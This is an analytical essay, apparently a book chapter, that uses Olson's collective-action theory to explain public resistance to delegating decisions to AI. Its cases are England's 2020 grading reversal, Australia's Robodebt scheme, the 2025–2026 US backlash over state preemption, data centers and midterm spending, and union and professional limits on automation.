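The lawsuits went ahead despite free riding, partly because a few people and organizations did the work for everyone else. Publicly funded legal services fought the scheme, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asked the government to consider that work when setting the services' budgets. The people who represented the others in the class action will each get A$20,000 to A$25,000 for years of inconvenience. This payment is a selective incentive, though they could not have counted on it when they started.

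### Why England moved faster

The British and Australian governments each harmed several hundred thousand people, so the number of victims does not explain why Britain backed down in four days while Australia took four years.

English students all learned their grades on the same morning. If the formula had lowered grades at random, 77% of those with three A-levels would have had at least one reduction (1 − 0.609³). The true figure must have been lower, because reductions clustered in particular schools and students, but almost any large school would still have had many angry people in one place. Robodebt averaged roughly 8,000 new debts a month in a country of 25 million, so someone who got a letter might not have known anyone else who had.

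Students could also compare their result with the higher grade that teachers who knew them thought they deserved, and news reports could show the two side by side. Welfare recipients had to find payslips that were often years old, then work out that the department had averaged their income. They might naturally have assumed that the department was right and that they had filled in a form wrongly. Community Legal Centres Australia adds that some could not answer the letters because of disability, disadvantage or distress.

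Students also had respected allies. Parents, teachers and head teachers vouched for them, and few people blamed 18-year-olds for missing exams that the government had canceled. The commission said Robodebt made many people feel like criminals, and it urged the welfare agency to avoid language that reinforces the shame of receiving benefits. Welfare debtors also had fewer legal protections, because a 2016 law had removed the six-year limit on recovering their debts. The commission saw no reason to treat them differently from other debtors.

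Standing probably mattered more than visibility in Australia. Newspapers, lawyers and community groups had been attacking the scheme since 2016, so the government and much of the public knew about it for almost three years before it stopped. Public servants also objected, but ministers dismissed or ignored them, so officials who speak up may protect the public less than assumed in the example of the benefits agency.

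Two other differences could explain the gap in speed. University places were filling up that week, which gave British ministers a deadline. They could also reverse course easily because the teachers' grades were already on file, while Australian ministers had to stop collecting money and refund what they had collected. Two cases are too few to show how much each difference contributed.

The English reversal let through the inflated grades that Ofqual had tried to prevent, and Taylor warned that the following year's students would have to compete with people who held them. That cost was diffuse, and those who bore it did not march. In Olson's terms, the students who had just lost a grade had a concentrated stake. Their victory shows that a large, unorganized group can act fast when each member loses a lot, but it is harder to organize people who each lose a little.

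### Bad results or delegation?

Most of the evidence suggests that people were objecting to wrong or unfair results. The grading formula had broad support while it was only a plan. Under the settlement that ended the protests, students kept the formula's grades wherever those were higher, and nobody campaigned to take them away. Teachers' grades replaced the rest, and because these were more generous, students had a good reason to prefer them regardless of who made the decision.

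Robodebt would have been just as unlawful if a clerk had done the arithmetic by hand. The commission proposed a consistent legal framework for automated decisions rather than an end to them. Under this framework, people could seek a review, agencies would explain in plain language how a system worked, and experts could inspect its rules. The commission also suggested a body to audit such systems.

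Ordinary exams also give reason to doubt that the public objects to calculation itself. Examiners use statistics every year to decide how many marks earn an A, and two examiners may disagree about the same essay. Ofqual tested its formula on the 2019 results, leaving out schools with few entries. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the formula gave more than 90% of students a grade within one of their real grade, which Ofqual considered broadly comparable to the consistency of marking. But Halfon's committee understood that the formula had predicted the exact grade only about 60% of the time, and a single grade can decide whether someone gets into medical school.

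Taylor concluded instead from the protests that a better algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable, because students had no chance to affect their results by showing what they could do in a fair test. On this view, people objected to having no say in how others judged them, as well as to the errors. That comes closer to an objection to delegation, though it would apply equally to a teacher who graded students without reading their work. Taylor also had an interest in the argument, since it implied that his organization had faced an impossible task rather than mishandled a feasible one.

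Determining whether people objected to the bad decisions or to delegation itself would require an accurate system that still took the decision away from people, or human officials who made equally bad decisions on the same scale. Neither country provided such a comparison. The many Americans in the Rutgers poll who wanted no AI in decisions such as hiring may dislike delegation itself, but answering a survey takes far less effort than protesting or suing.

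The protests in England and the lawsuits in Australia started with people who could show what they had personally lost, such as a lower grade or money taken for a false debt. If an agency replaced its officials with software that decided every case correctly, opponents would have no such people to start with, even though the public might still lose the protection that the officials had provided.

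The revolts had a limited effect on later delegation. In January 2021, when the pandemic stopped exams again, education secretary Gavin Williamson promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms." The Office for Statistics Regulation worried that public bodies would avoid useful statistical models for fear of another backlash. Yet by 2025 the British welfare system was using AI, and the Ada Lovelace Institute found that few people knew about it.

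## The American backlash against AI in 2025 and 2026

The students and welfare recipients who fought automated decisions in England and Australia had each suffered a specific loss. Opposition to AI spread much further in the United States in 2025 and 2026, though most of the people who joined it had not lost a grade, a benefit or a job. It appeared in a Senate vote on state laws, then in towns that refused to host data centers, and finally in the congressional elections of November 2026.

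### A moratorium fails by 99 votes to 1

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most of their AI laws. Overriding state law with federal law is called *preemption*. Supporters argued that companies could not build AI under fifty different sets of rules. The bill covered "automated decision systems" as well as AI models, so it would have blocked many state rules on AI delegation, such as limits on software that screens job applicants.

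On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had negotiated a compromise to shorten it to five years, but then abandoned the deal and proposed removing it. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

Many opponents of the moratorium on state AI laws were already organized, so its defeat in the Senate was not simply a case of a scattered public beating a concentrated interest. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had written to Congress to object. They stood to lose authority, and they had salaried staff to draft the letters. Tennessee's music industry wanted to keep a state law against AI imitations of singers' voices. The vote also overstates how many senators disliked the moratorium, because Ted Cruz of Texas, who had led the effort to pass it, voted with the majority once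 he had clearly lost.

The opponents also had the easier task because they were defending existing law. Their victory left states free to limit AI delegation but did not impose any limits.

Preemption returned in December 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested every federal move toward preemption since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

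In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft applied to state laws on AI development and in return offered twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

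Obernolte tried again in July with the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan cosponsored. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, intended to avoid a patchwork of state regulation. Trahan has since revised the bill to keep stronger state laws in force, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

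Over a year and a half, the proposals shrank from a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws to a three-year freeze on some of them, and then to a bill that left stronger state laws alone. The AI industry grew much richer over that time, so on a simple reading of Stigler, the proposals should have expanded.

### Towns that refuse data centers

A data center is a building full of computers, and the largest ones now train and run AI systems. They use a lot of electricity and often water, and they employ few people once built. In the first three months of 2026, local opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion, about as many projects as in all of 2025. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) takes these figures from Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes.

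Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed a data center in their community, 14% were comfortable with one nearby, and 77% worried about higher electricity costs.

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and they voted against data centers in all but one. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 21 of the measures in Ohio. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned all data centers. Illinois had seven measures, some of them only advisory.

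By August, before the vote, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had paused new connections to the state's power grid pending an audit and wanted data center companies to pay for their own infrastructure. *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (Curi, 2026) reports that the industry group Build American AI praised that approach. The group had about $50 million in cash and planned to advertise in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Its message was that data centers should benefit communities first, which suggests that the industry expected to have to share its gains.

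Opponents can lose even when local officials side with them. In Saline township, Michigan, officials voted to reject a data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued the town of 3,000 people, forced a settlement, and went ahead with construction. *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) uses the case to argue that campaigns do best against early, speculative proposals that might never have been built. If this is right, the $130 billion overstates what the opponents prevented. The federal government has also signaled that it may override state objections or build on its own land.

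### A neighbor with a reason to pay

Olson's theory can explain much of this activity, because a data center's costs are not diffuse within the town that hosts it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a data center would cut the value of the nearest house by $80,000, and that a lawyer could certainly stop it for $60,000. The homeowner would gain even by paying the whole bill alone, which makes the town a privileged group in Olson's terms. If ten neighbors faced the same loss, they could pay $6,000 each, and each would know who had refused.

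Other residents have less at stake, but a hearing takes only an evening to attend, and they can see who else came. They can also trace the harm easily, since the building has an address and an owner. Someone who loses a little influence because an insurer has replaced its adjusters with AI has no hearing to attend and may never learn that it happened.

A town that blocks a data center also protects mainly itself. The developer can build in the next county, and an insurer in Ohio can run its claims software on computers in Virginia. Local bans would slow AI delegation nationally only if there were enough of them to make computing power scarce.

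In the illustration of seven competing firms, AI costs $30 per task and the firms automate 65% of their work. If scarcity raised the price to $40, each firm would save $60 per task instead of $70 and would stop at 55%. A price of $60 would reduce automation to 35%, as the $30 tax would. But the extra money would go to existing data center owners instead of the government, and people would also pay the higher price for harmless uses.

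Workers lose bargaining power when AI can do their jobs, but control over land still gives a town leverage. Even if all its residents have lost their jobs, the town can refuse a building permit, unless a higher government takes that power away.

### What $250 million bought in the midterms

American *super PACs* are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with the candidates they support. Super PACs representing cryptocurrency and AI interests spent $250 million in the 2026 elections, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). About $170 million of this was crypto money. The AI groups spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

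Two rival networks dominated the AI spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) on Bores. Leading the Future succeeded in defeating Bores, who finished second, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

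After that, the AI groups mostly avoided close contests. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, largely in safe seats.

The crypto industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, kept spending on elections. By White's count after the election, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only ten of the 18 competitive races. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went toward supporting candidates who lost. The table lists some of the contests in which crypto or AI groups spent money and includes figures from White's race-by-race list, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

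| Contest | Who spent, and on what | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio Senate | Crypto groups, $64 million to stop Sherrod Brown | Brown |
| Nebraska Senate | Fairshake, $13.5 million against Dan Osborn | Pete Ricketts, Osborn's opponent |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Annie Andrews |
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, over $8.1 million against Bores; Public First, about $15 million for him | Micah Lasher |
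| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Manny Rutinel, Evans's opponent |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her in the general election | Don Davis, Buckhout's opponent |

The groups described the results very differently. A Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, "a roughly 92% success rate." White counted 84 of 92, nearly the same, but points out that most of those candidates would have won anyway. Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," although many Republicans it had backed also lost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

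### Did the public beat the money?

Fairshake's record in close races is about what chance would produce. If a coin toss had decided each of the 18 races, Fairshake would have won ten or more about 41% of the time. Its money may still have helped, because a super PAC may spend most where its candidate is already in trouble. But the record is hard to reconcile with the idea that an industry can simply buy the legislators it wants.

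The morning after the election, White listed nine competitive races that the crypto and AI groups had lost, and they had supported the Republican in all nine. Republicans did badly everywhere, and Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in January 2027. Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign. Chow (2026) gives it a larger role in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, arguing that anger over data centers helped Democrats win. To find out how much the issue mattered, researchers would need to compare Republicans backed by AI money with similar Republicans who were not.

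In Texas, the issue and the wave are especially hard to separate. Both the new senator, James Talarico, and the new governor, Gina Hinojosa, ran against data centers. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Talarico wanted to end a sales tax exemption projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural voters had connected these tax breaks with the closing of their schools. This is political entrepreneurship in Wilson's sense. Few people would campaign over their own share of a tax exemption, but a candidate can present it to millions of voters as the reason their school has no money.

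Crypto money makes the evidence even harder to interpret. The crypto industry spent $64 million against Sherrod Brown because of his views on cryptocurrency, while Brown made data centers a central theme of his campaign and called his opponent "the face of data centers." His victory shows that a candidate can survive that much spending, but the race was not a contest between AI companies' money and the public.

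The ballot measures are better evidence of public opinion because voters were deciding only about data centers. The results were also the same in places the Democratic wave hardly reached, such as Piqua, Urbana and Upper Sandusky, which are in counties Trump carried easily in 2024. Voting on a measure takes almost no effort, so these results fit Olson's concession that people will act when the effort is small enough. Somebody still had to put each measure on the ballot, but that takes far fewer signatures in a small town than in a national campaign.

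Opponents of the industry also relied on large donors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, and the company gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections. A super PAC focused on AI regulation and funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen spent $977,000 to help Rutinel in his Colorado primary. These donors resemble the outside patrons who, in Walker's survey, started most citizen groups. They may be sincere, and they may also profit. Schneier and Sanders argue that heavier regulation would suit Anthropic's image as the AI company that takes compliance seriously.

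The Guardrails Alliance comes closer to the kind of organizing Olson thought unlikely. Rank-and-file employees of AI companies organized it, and it collects small donations. It spent more against Buckhout in the general election than Leading the Future had spent for her in the primary. But its founders know the industry from inside and can find each other at work, unlike ordinary members of a scattered public.

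Industry spending was more successful where fewer people were paying attention. White's *Election results* page shows that 72% of the $133.8 million that crypto and AI super PACs spent on primaries in 88 seats went to the winning side. Their spending on safe candidates may also have bought influence, since a legislator who did not need the help may still feel grateful for it or fear that the money will go to a challenger next time. Neither effect would appear in a list of winners and losers. Lobbying also continues between elections, whatever voters decide.

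The strongest sign of public power may be that the industry held back money it could have spent. Leading the Future finished the campaign with more than $20 million unspent, so it could have afforded to enter more close races. Observers told Sledge that AI groups had realized how unpopular the technology was. If so, millions of voters deterred a concentrated interest without joining an organization or donating money.

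The backlash is a serious problem for the fourth premise of the argument from Olson and Stigler, that a few large gainers shape the rules. It is a smaller problem for the third premise, that people do not organize against losses that are small for each person, because the campaigns that drew the most people concerned land, electricity bills and tax breaks. These are larger or easier to see than a small loss of influence.

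### Three explanations of the data center fight

Brookings favors the explanation that people who fight data centers are objecting to AI rather than to the buildings. It describes data centers as the most visible form of AI and therefore a proxy for public anxiety about jobs and daily life. On this account, voting on a building permit gives people a say that they lack when their employer decides whether to replace them.

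That would help anyone hoping to limit AI delegation, because the same voters might support other limits if someone proposed them. But much of the opposition would exist even if the buildings had nothing to do with AI, since people also fight warehouses, prisons and wind farms. Comparing it with opposition to other kinds of projects that are equally large and noisy would show how much of the hostility is due to AI.

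Schneier and Sanders accept that many people oppose data centers to express anger about AI, but they think this could help AI companies. They see the greatest danger as the concentration of wealth and power in these companies, which hope to capture the value of whole industries such as law, design and software. The companies can tolerate losing a significant fraction of their building proposals, and they would rather argue about how fast they build than about whether their products should replace teachers and doctors. Schneier and Sanders call data center opposition "just a starting point" and want campaigners to move on to taxes on AI computing, state regulation, publicly controlled AI and public financing of elections.

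They have no direct evidence that the companies welcome this fight, and the industry's spending on data center advertising suggests it would rather avoid it. Their argument about attention is stronger. Volunteers have limited time, and a group that spends it all on zoning hearings has none left for the welfare office that is replacing its staff with AI. But people who have won one fight already know each other and have a mailing list, which solves part of Olson's problem for the next one.

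*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, argues that the real backlash against AI has not begun. It distinguishes anxiety from backlash, which would include concrete demands for punitive policies. In a Fox News poll from that spring, at most 1% of respondents named AI as the country's most important issue. The essay also finds most state bills on AI modest. Many concern child safety and schools, while those on work mainly restrict employee monitoring and the use of AI to decide whom to hire or fire.

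The essay predicts a backlash if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people clearly blame AI. It describes this threshold as arbitrary, but argues that each extra point of unemployment has recently cost the president's party about one point of the vote, so a two-point rise could have changed the outcome of the 2024 election.

Concentrated job losses can also mobilize people who have lost little or nothing themselves. Stigler observed in 1973 that economic downturns shift far more votes than the number of people directly harmed could explain. Later research suggests that voters judge the economy partly by how their friends, neighbors and people like them are doing.

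Part of the essay has become outdated since May, because voters passed several outright bans on data centers in November, and such bans are concrete and punitive. The essay anticipated this objection by suggesting that these campaigns had more to do with dislike of local construction than with AI. Its claim about priorities has held up better, because candidates seldom made AI their main subject.

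If the prediction is right, a backlash over jobs could come while workers can still strike, since unemployment could rise by two points and leave more than nine in ten American workers employed. But delegation that causes no layoffs would not trigger this backlash. Lemonade grew for years without hiring many more people, and an agency that moves its officials to other duties adds nobody to the unemployment figures, even if humans no longer decide who receives benefits.

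The essay also questions whether AI companies can prevent a backlash by offering to share their gains. OpenAI has proposed a 32-hour week without loss of pay and a public wealth fund, and Anthropic has discussed taxes on computing power. The essay compares such plans to a settlement offer made before negotiations have started, since the people who would receive the money have not organized and nobody can accept on their behalf. Olson's problem would therefore hinder even a generous industry, because the only representative of the public it could bargain with is a government that it also lobbies.

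### What has become law

By December 2026 Congress had passed no general law on advanced AI. Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, John Kennedy wanted a way to shut AI systems down, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Stanciuc found no timetable for a vote on any of them (2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

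Without waiting for Congress, the White House has told the leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) also compares the three main proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable."

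Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Democratic senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican among its three backers, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others.

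Most of these powers concern how dangerous a model is. A model could pass every evaluation and still take over the work of a thousand benefits officials. One clause of the SAFE AI Act does concern delegation. It would let the regulator require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" as they develop new models, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The clause would not apply to insurers, hospitals or welfare offices.

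The table compares these measures by how directly they would affect AI delegation.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Effect on AI delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | Removed by the Senate in July 2025 | Would have blocked many state limits |
| State rules on automated hiring and firing | Some in force, others before legislatures | Direct, in the decisions they cover |
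| Local data center bans | Approved in several towns in November 2026 | Indirect, if computing becomes scarcer |
| FRONTIER Act and MONITOR Act | Proposed | Little, beyond keeping some models off the market |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Direct, but only for AI research by developers |

The state rules on hiring and firing have attracted far less attention than superintelligence or data centers, yet they come closest to regulating delegation in ordinary life. The 2025 moratorium mattered partly because it would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing many such rules.

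Time may also be short. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into force. A bill signed in mid-2027 would not take full effect until around the end of 2028. President Trump could veto any bill before then, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers.

### The quarrel over handing decisions to AI

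While voters argued about electricity bills, leaders of AI companies publicly debated delegation. In an October 2026 lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, who had earlier proposed private certifiers for AI developers and now headed strategic futures at OpenAI, said the industry had largely accepted that AI would take increasing control of governments and companies. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes Ball's explanation: "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable." Ball urged the audience to reject the idea, and published the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), a statement of personal views.

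*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes the same resignation. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that permanent rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but he could see no other once superintelligence existed.

Such a belief would make Olson's problem worse. In the hypothetical campaign to limit delegation, a $20 gift could make sense for someone who cared a little about strangers, because it slightly raised the chance of success. Someone who thinks the outcome is inevitable believes a gift wouldn't change that chance, so they have no reason to give, however much they care. If enough people think this, nobody funds the campaign and the prediction comes true.

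On November 25, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited Amodei's earlier remark that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. The reasoning is that once AI is demonstrably better at preventing deaths, insisting on human control means more people die. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

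Without naming Anthropic, rivals objected to the idea of a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that society should not accept a handover, and Altman called for people to have agency over the future. Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), Mills writes that Amodei distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it carry out a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. The news site Axios stood by its original report.

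Amodei's distinction between giving AI tasks and putting it in charge of society is useful for a single decision. But it leaves out the process that worries Kulveit and colleagues, in which people can lose influence through millions of decisions to delegate tasks such as paying insurance claims, assessing disability applications and drafting regulations. This can happen without any company or government putting AI in charge of society. Amodei did say it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI that threaten severe job losses, which would limit delegation whether or not anyone called it governing.

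His rivals' statements have the same gap. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30), Altman and Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits would not affect an insurer that used a much weaker system to handle its claims. Every company in the dispute sells products that automate work, and a promise to keep people in control of the future costs them little unless it also restricts what their customers can delegate.

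Mills reports that some AI leaders were privately annoyed by the talk of handing over decisions because they feared it would feed the public backlash. Politicians had begun to use the backlash. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, said that week that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents."

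## Organized workers and other ways to overcome free riding

Some people who object to AI delegation already belong to organizations. Hollywood's screenwriters and dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts had unions, with staff, dues and experience of striking, long before their employers could hand much of their work to machines. Each member's job was also at stake, so Olson would have expected them to fight.

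### The screenwriters' contracts

In its 2023 negotiations, the Writers Guild of America first proposed that studios not use AI to write or rewrite scripts. The studios refused and offered annual meetings about technology instead, according to Vice's *The Hollywood Writers Strike Is Over and Yes Studios Can Use AI*.

The writers went on strike and won contract terms on AI, not just meetings about it. According to WGA East's *Summary of the 2023 WGA MBA*, companies can't use AI-generated material to reduce a writer's credit or make writers use AI. Writers may use AI if the company agrees, and the company has to tell them if any material it gives them came from AI.

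Studios can still generate scripts with AI, but doing so saves them less money. WGA West's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a studio can't hand a writer an AI-generated screenplay and pay only a rewrite fee, because the writer counts as the first author.

The 2023 contract also sets a minimum number of writers for most series, from three for six episodes or fewer to six for 13 or more. This rule doesn't mention AI, but a studio that used software to do two writers' work would still have to employ both.

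The 2026 contract keeps these terms and adds one about training AI. Companies that license writers' work to train a commercial AI system must notify the guild, which can ask to discuss the license and any payment to writers but can't veto the license. The main subject of the negotiations was the writers' health fund, which will receive at least $321 million in additional contributions, according to WGA West's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*. WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* explains that the guild accepted a four-year contract to get that money. The AI terms therefore run until May 2030, although AI will probably change a great deal before then.

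### The dockworkers' contract

In October 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) shut down container shipping on the East and Gulf Coasts for three days. According to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, the 20,000 strikers won a 62% raise over six years but went back to work with automation unsettled. They approved a full contract in February 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that the contract gives ports more leeway to modernize, provided they hire workers when they do.

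The contract, published by the employers' alliance, USMX, bans fully automated terminals and equipment until September 2030. It defines "fully automated" as "devoid of human interaction" and also bans remote control of the cranes that load and unload ships.

The rules for the cranes that stack containers in the yard are looser. At a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, these cranes move partly on their own and workers place the containers by video, so the employer can assign several cranes to one person. The contract leaves existing cranes as they are. It requires one operator for each new crane, but only while the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time.

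An employer who wants to introduce other labor-saving technology must first negotiate with the local union for up to 120 days. If they can't agree, a national committee has 30 days to settle the dispute before it goes to an arbitrator. The union can therefore delay the technology by six months or more, but the arbitrator can overrule the union.

A terminal that breaks these rules owes $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which a large terminal might be willing to pay. Dockworkers may also refuse to work if the terminal won't acknowledge the violation, which is probably the stronger threat.

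### Jobs or influence?

These unions fight for their members, but they could protect everyone else's influence as a by-product. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Position* that people lose influence as AI replaces their labor, so a contract that keeps people at work should slow the loss. Dockworkers have sometimes used their leverage for a public cause. In 1984, members of a separate West Coast union protested apartheid by refusing for 11 days to unload South African cargo in San Francisco. Automatic cranes would have unloaded it, and Labor Notes says that port employers want automation partly to weaken such actions.

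But a union can also sell its members' leverage. Since 1960, shipping companies have paid dockworkers a royalty on container cargo to make up for the jobs that containers eliminated. The ILA collects 10% of these royalties in dues, compared with 0.9% of ordinary pay. The public, however, gets no compensation for losing workers who could have refused to handle a cargo.

In a message to members during the negotiations, the ILA said it welcomed new technology "only when a human being remains at the helm." It objected that automation replaces jobs and erodes work the union has fought to protect. The writers' guild has taken on somewhat wider causes, endorsing a bill on labeling AI-generated content, which would help viewers, and backing publishers in court against AI companies. Neither union has much reason to spend its members' dues defending the role of the officials who decide disability claims.

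Consumers may pay for what the unions win. Suppose, with invented figures, that the limits on port automation cost consumers $1 billion a year in higher prices. That would be about $3 for each American, or $50,000 for each of the 20,000 dockworkers. In this case the workers are the small group with a large stake, and consumers are the latent group.

The cost is uncertain. Port operators complain that American ports are falling behind more automated ones in Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore. But UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and Dockwork Report* (2023) found little evidence worldwide that large-scale port automation earns back its cost. According to S&P Global, port directors and terminal operators told federal auditors that automation sometimes reduces productivity. The research also tends to favor whoever paid for it. SupplyChainBrain describes two 2022 studies, one commissioned by West Coast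 employers and the other by a dockworkers' union, that reached opposite conclusions about jobs.

If automation saves ports little money, banning it costs shoppers little. But employers would then have less reason to automate, except to weaken strikes.

### Professions that keep a human by law

Licensed professions can keep people involved in decisions without striking. Since January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has required a doctor or another qualified professional to make the decision when a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. The state's medical association sponsored the law. Later in 2025, Illinois banned AI therapy but let licensed therapists use AI for paperwork.

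Patients may benefit from such laws, especially those whose cases the software's designers didn't foresee. But a profession can also demand human involvement just to protect its income. Econlib's *AI vs the Rent Seekers* applies the argument of Olson's later book, *The Rise and Decline of Nations*, that small organized groups accumulate in a stable country and slow its adoption of new technology. The essay predicts that Germany's tax advisers might lobby to make AI-prepared tax returns invalid without a professional's stamp.

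If ten million taxpayers each paid $100 a year for a tax adviser's stamp, the total would be $1 billion a year. The stamp would do little for collective human influence, because a tax adviser has no authority over the government. By contrast, an official who can refuse an unlawful order protects people outside the profession. Professions have a reason to lobby for both kinds of human role, so their support for a rule is poor evidence that it serves the public.

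### Benefits for members and federations of small groups

Selective incentives and federations of small branches both weaken the premise that large groups of people with small losses don't organize.

Each local branch of the dockworkers' union bargains over the machines in its own port, but employers know that every port on the coast may strike when the contract expires. This structure took decades to build, and only about one in ten American workers belongs to any union.

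People without a union would need another reason to join a group. An association of patients, for instance, could help its members appeal automated refusals and spend part of their dues on lobbying. The risk is that members' other needs will take priority over AI, as the writers' guild's health plan did in 2026.

A coalition of existing groups would avoid some of the work of recruiting. In March 2026 a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First told Transformer that people worried about extinction need allies who are worried about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that such a coalition would drop its demands about extinction risk. A coalition could also drop demands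 to protect collective human influence, because they are harder to explain than demands about layoffs and easier to give up in negotiations.

### Pledges that bind only if others sign

A conditional pledge can prevent free riding if it takes effect only once everyone has signed. In the layoff model, seven firms would each earn $6.13 per job by automating 35% of their work, but competition drives them to 65%, where each earns $1.63. The table shows what one firm would earn under such a pledge to stop at 35%.

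| | The other six sign | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| This firm signs | +$6.13 | +$1.63 |
| This firm refuses | +$1.63 | +$1.63 |

Signing never costs the firm anything, and refusing may cost it $4.50. The pledge therefore weakens the premise that each firm gains by delegating more. But once the pledge takes effect, a firm that secretly returns to 65% earns $10.63, so the firms need a way to detect cheating and a penalty of more than $4.50 per job. New competitors could also ignore the pledge, and a court might treat it as an illegal cartel.

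If a pledge needs signatures from all of thousands of firms, at least one will refuse, but requiring fewer signatures would bring back free riding, as Olson pointed out. The economist Alexander Tabarrok suggested paying signers a small bonus if a pledge failed, so that they would gain from signing whether or not it succeeded. A patron would still have to risk the money for the bonuses.

The protesters outside Anthropic asked the heads of AI companies for a pledge of this kind, a promise to pause development if every other company did. An executive could make that promise at little risk, since one company's refusal would release them from it.

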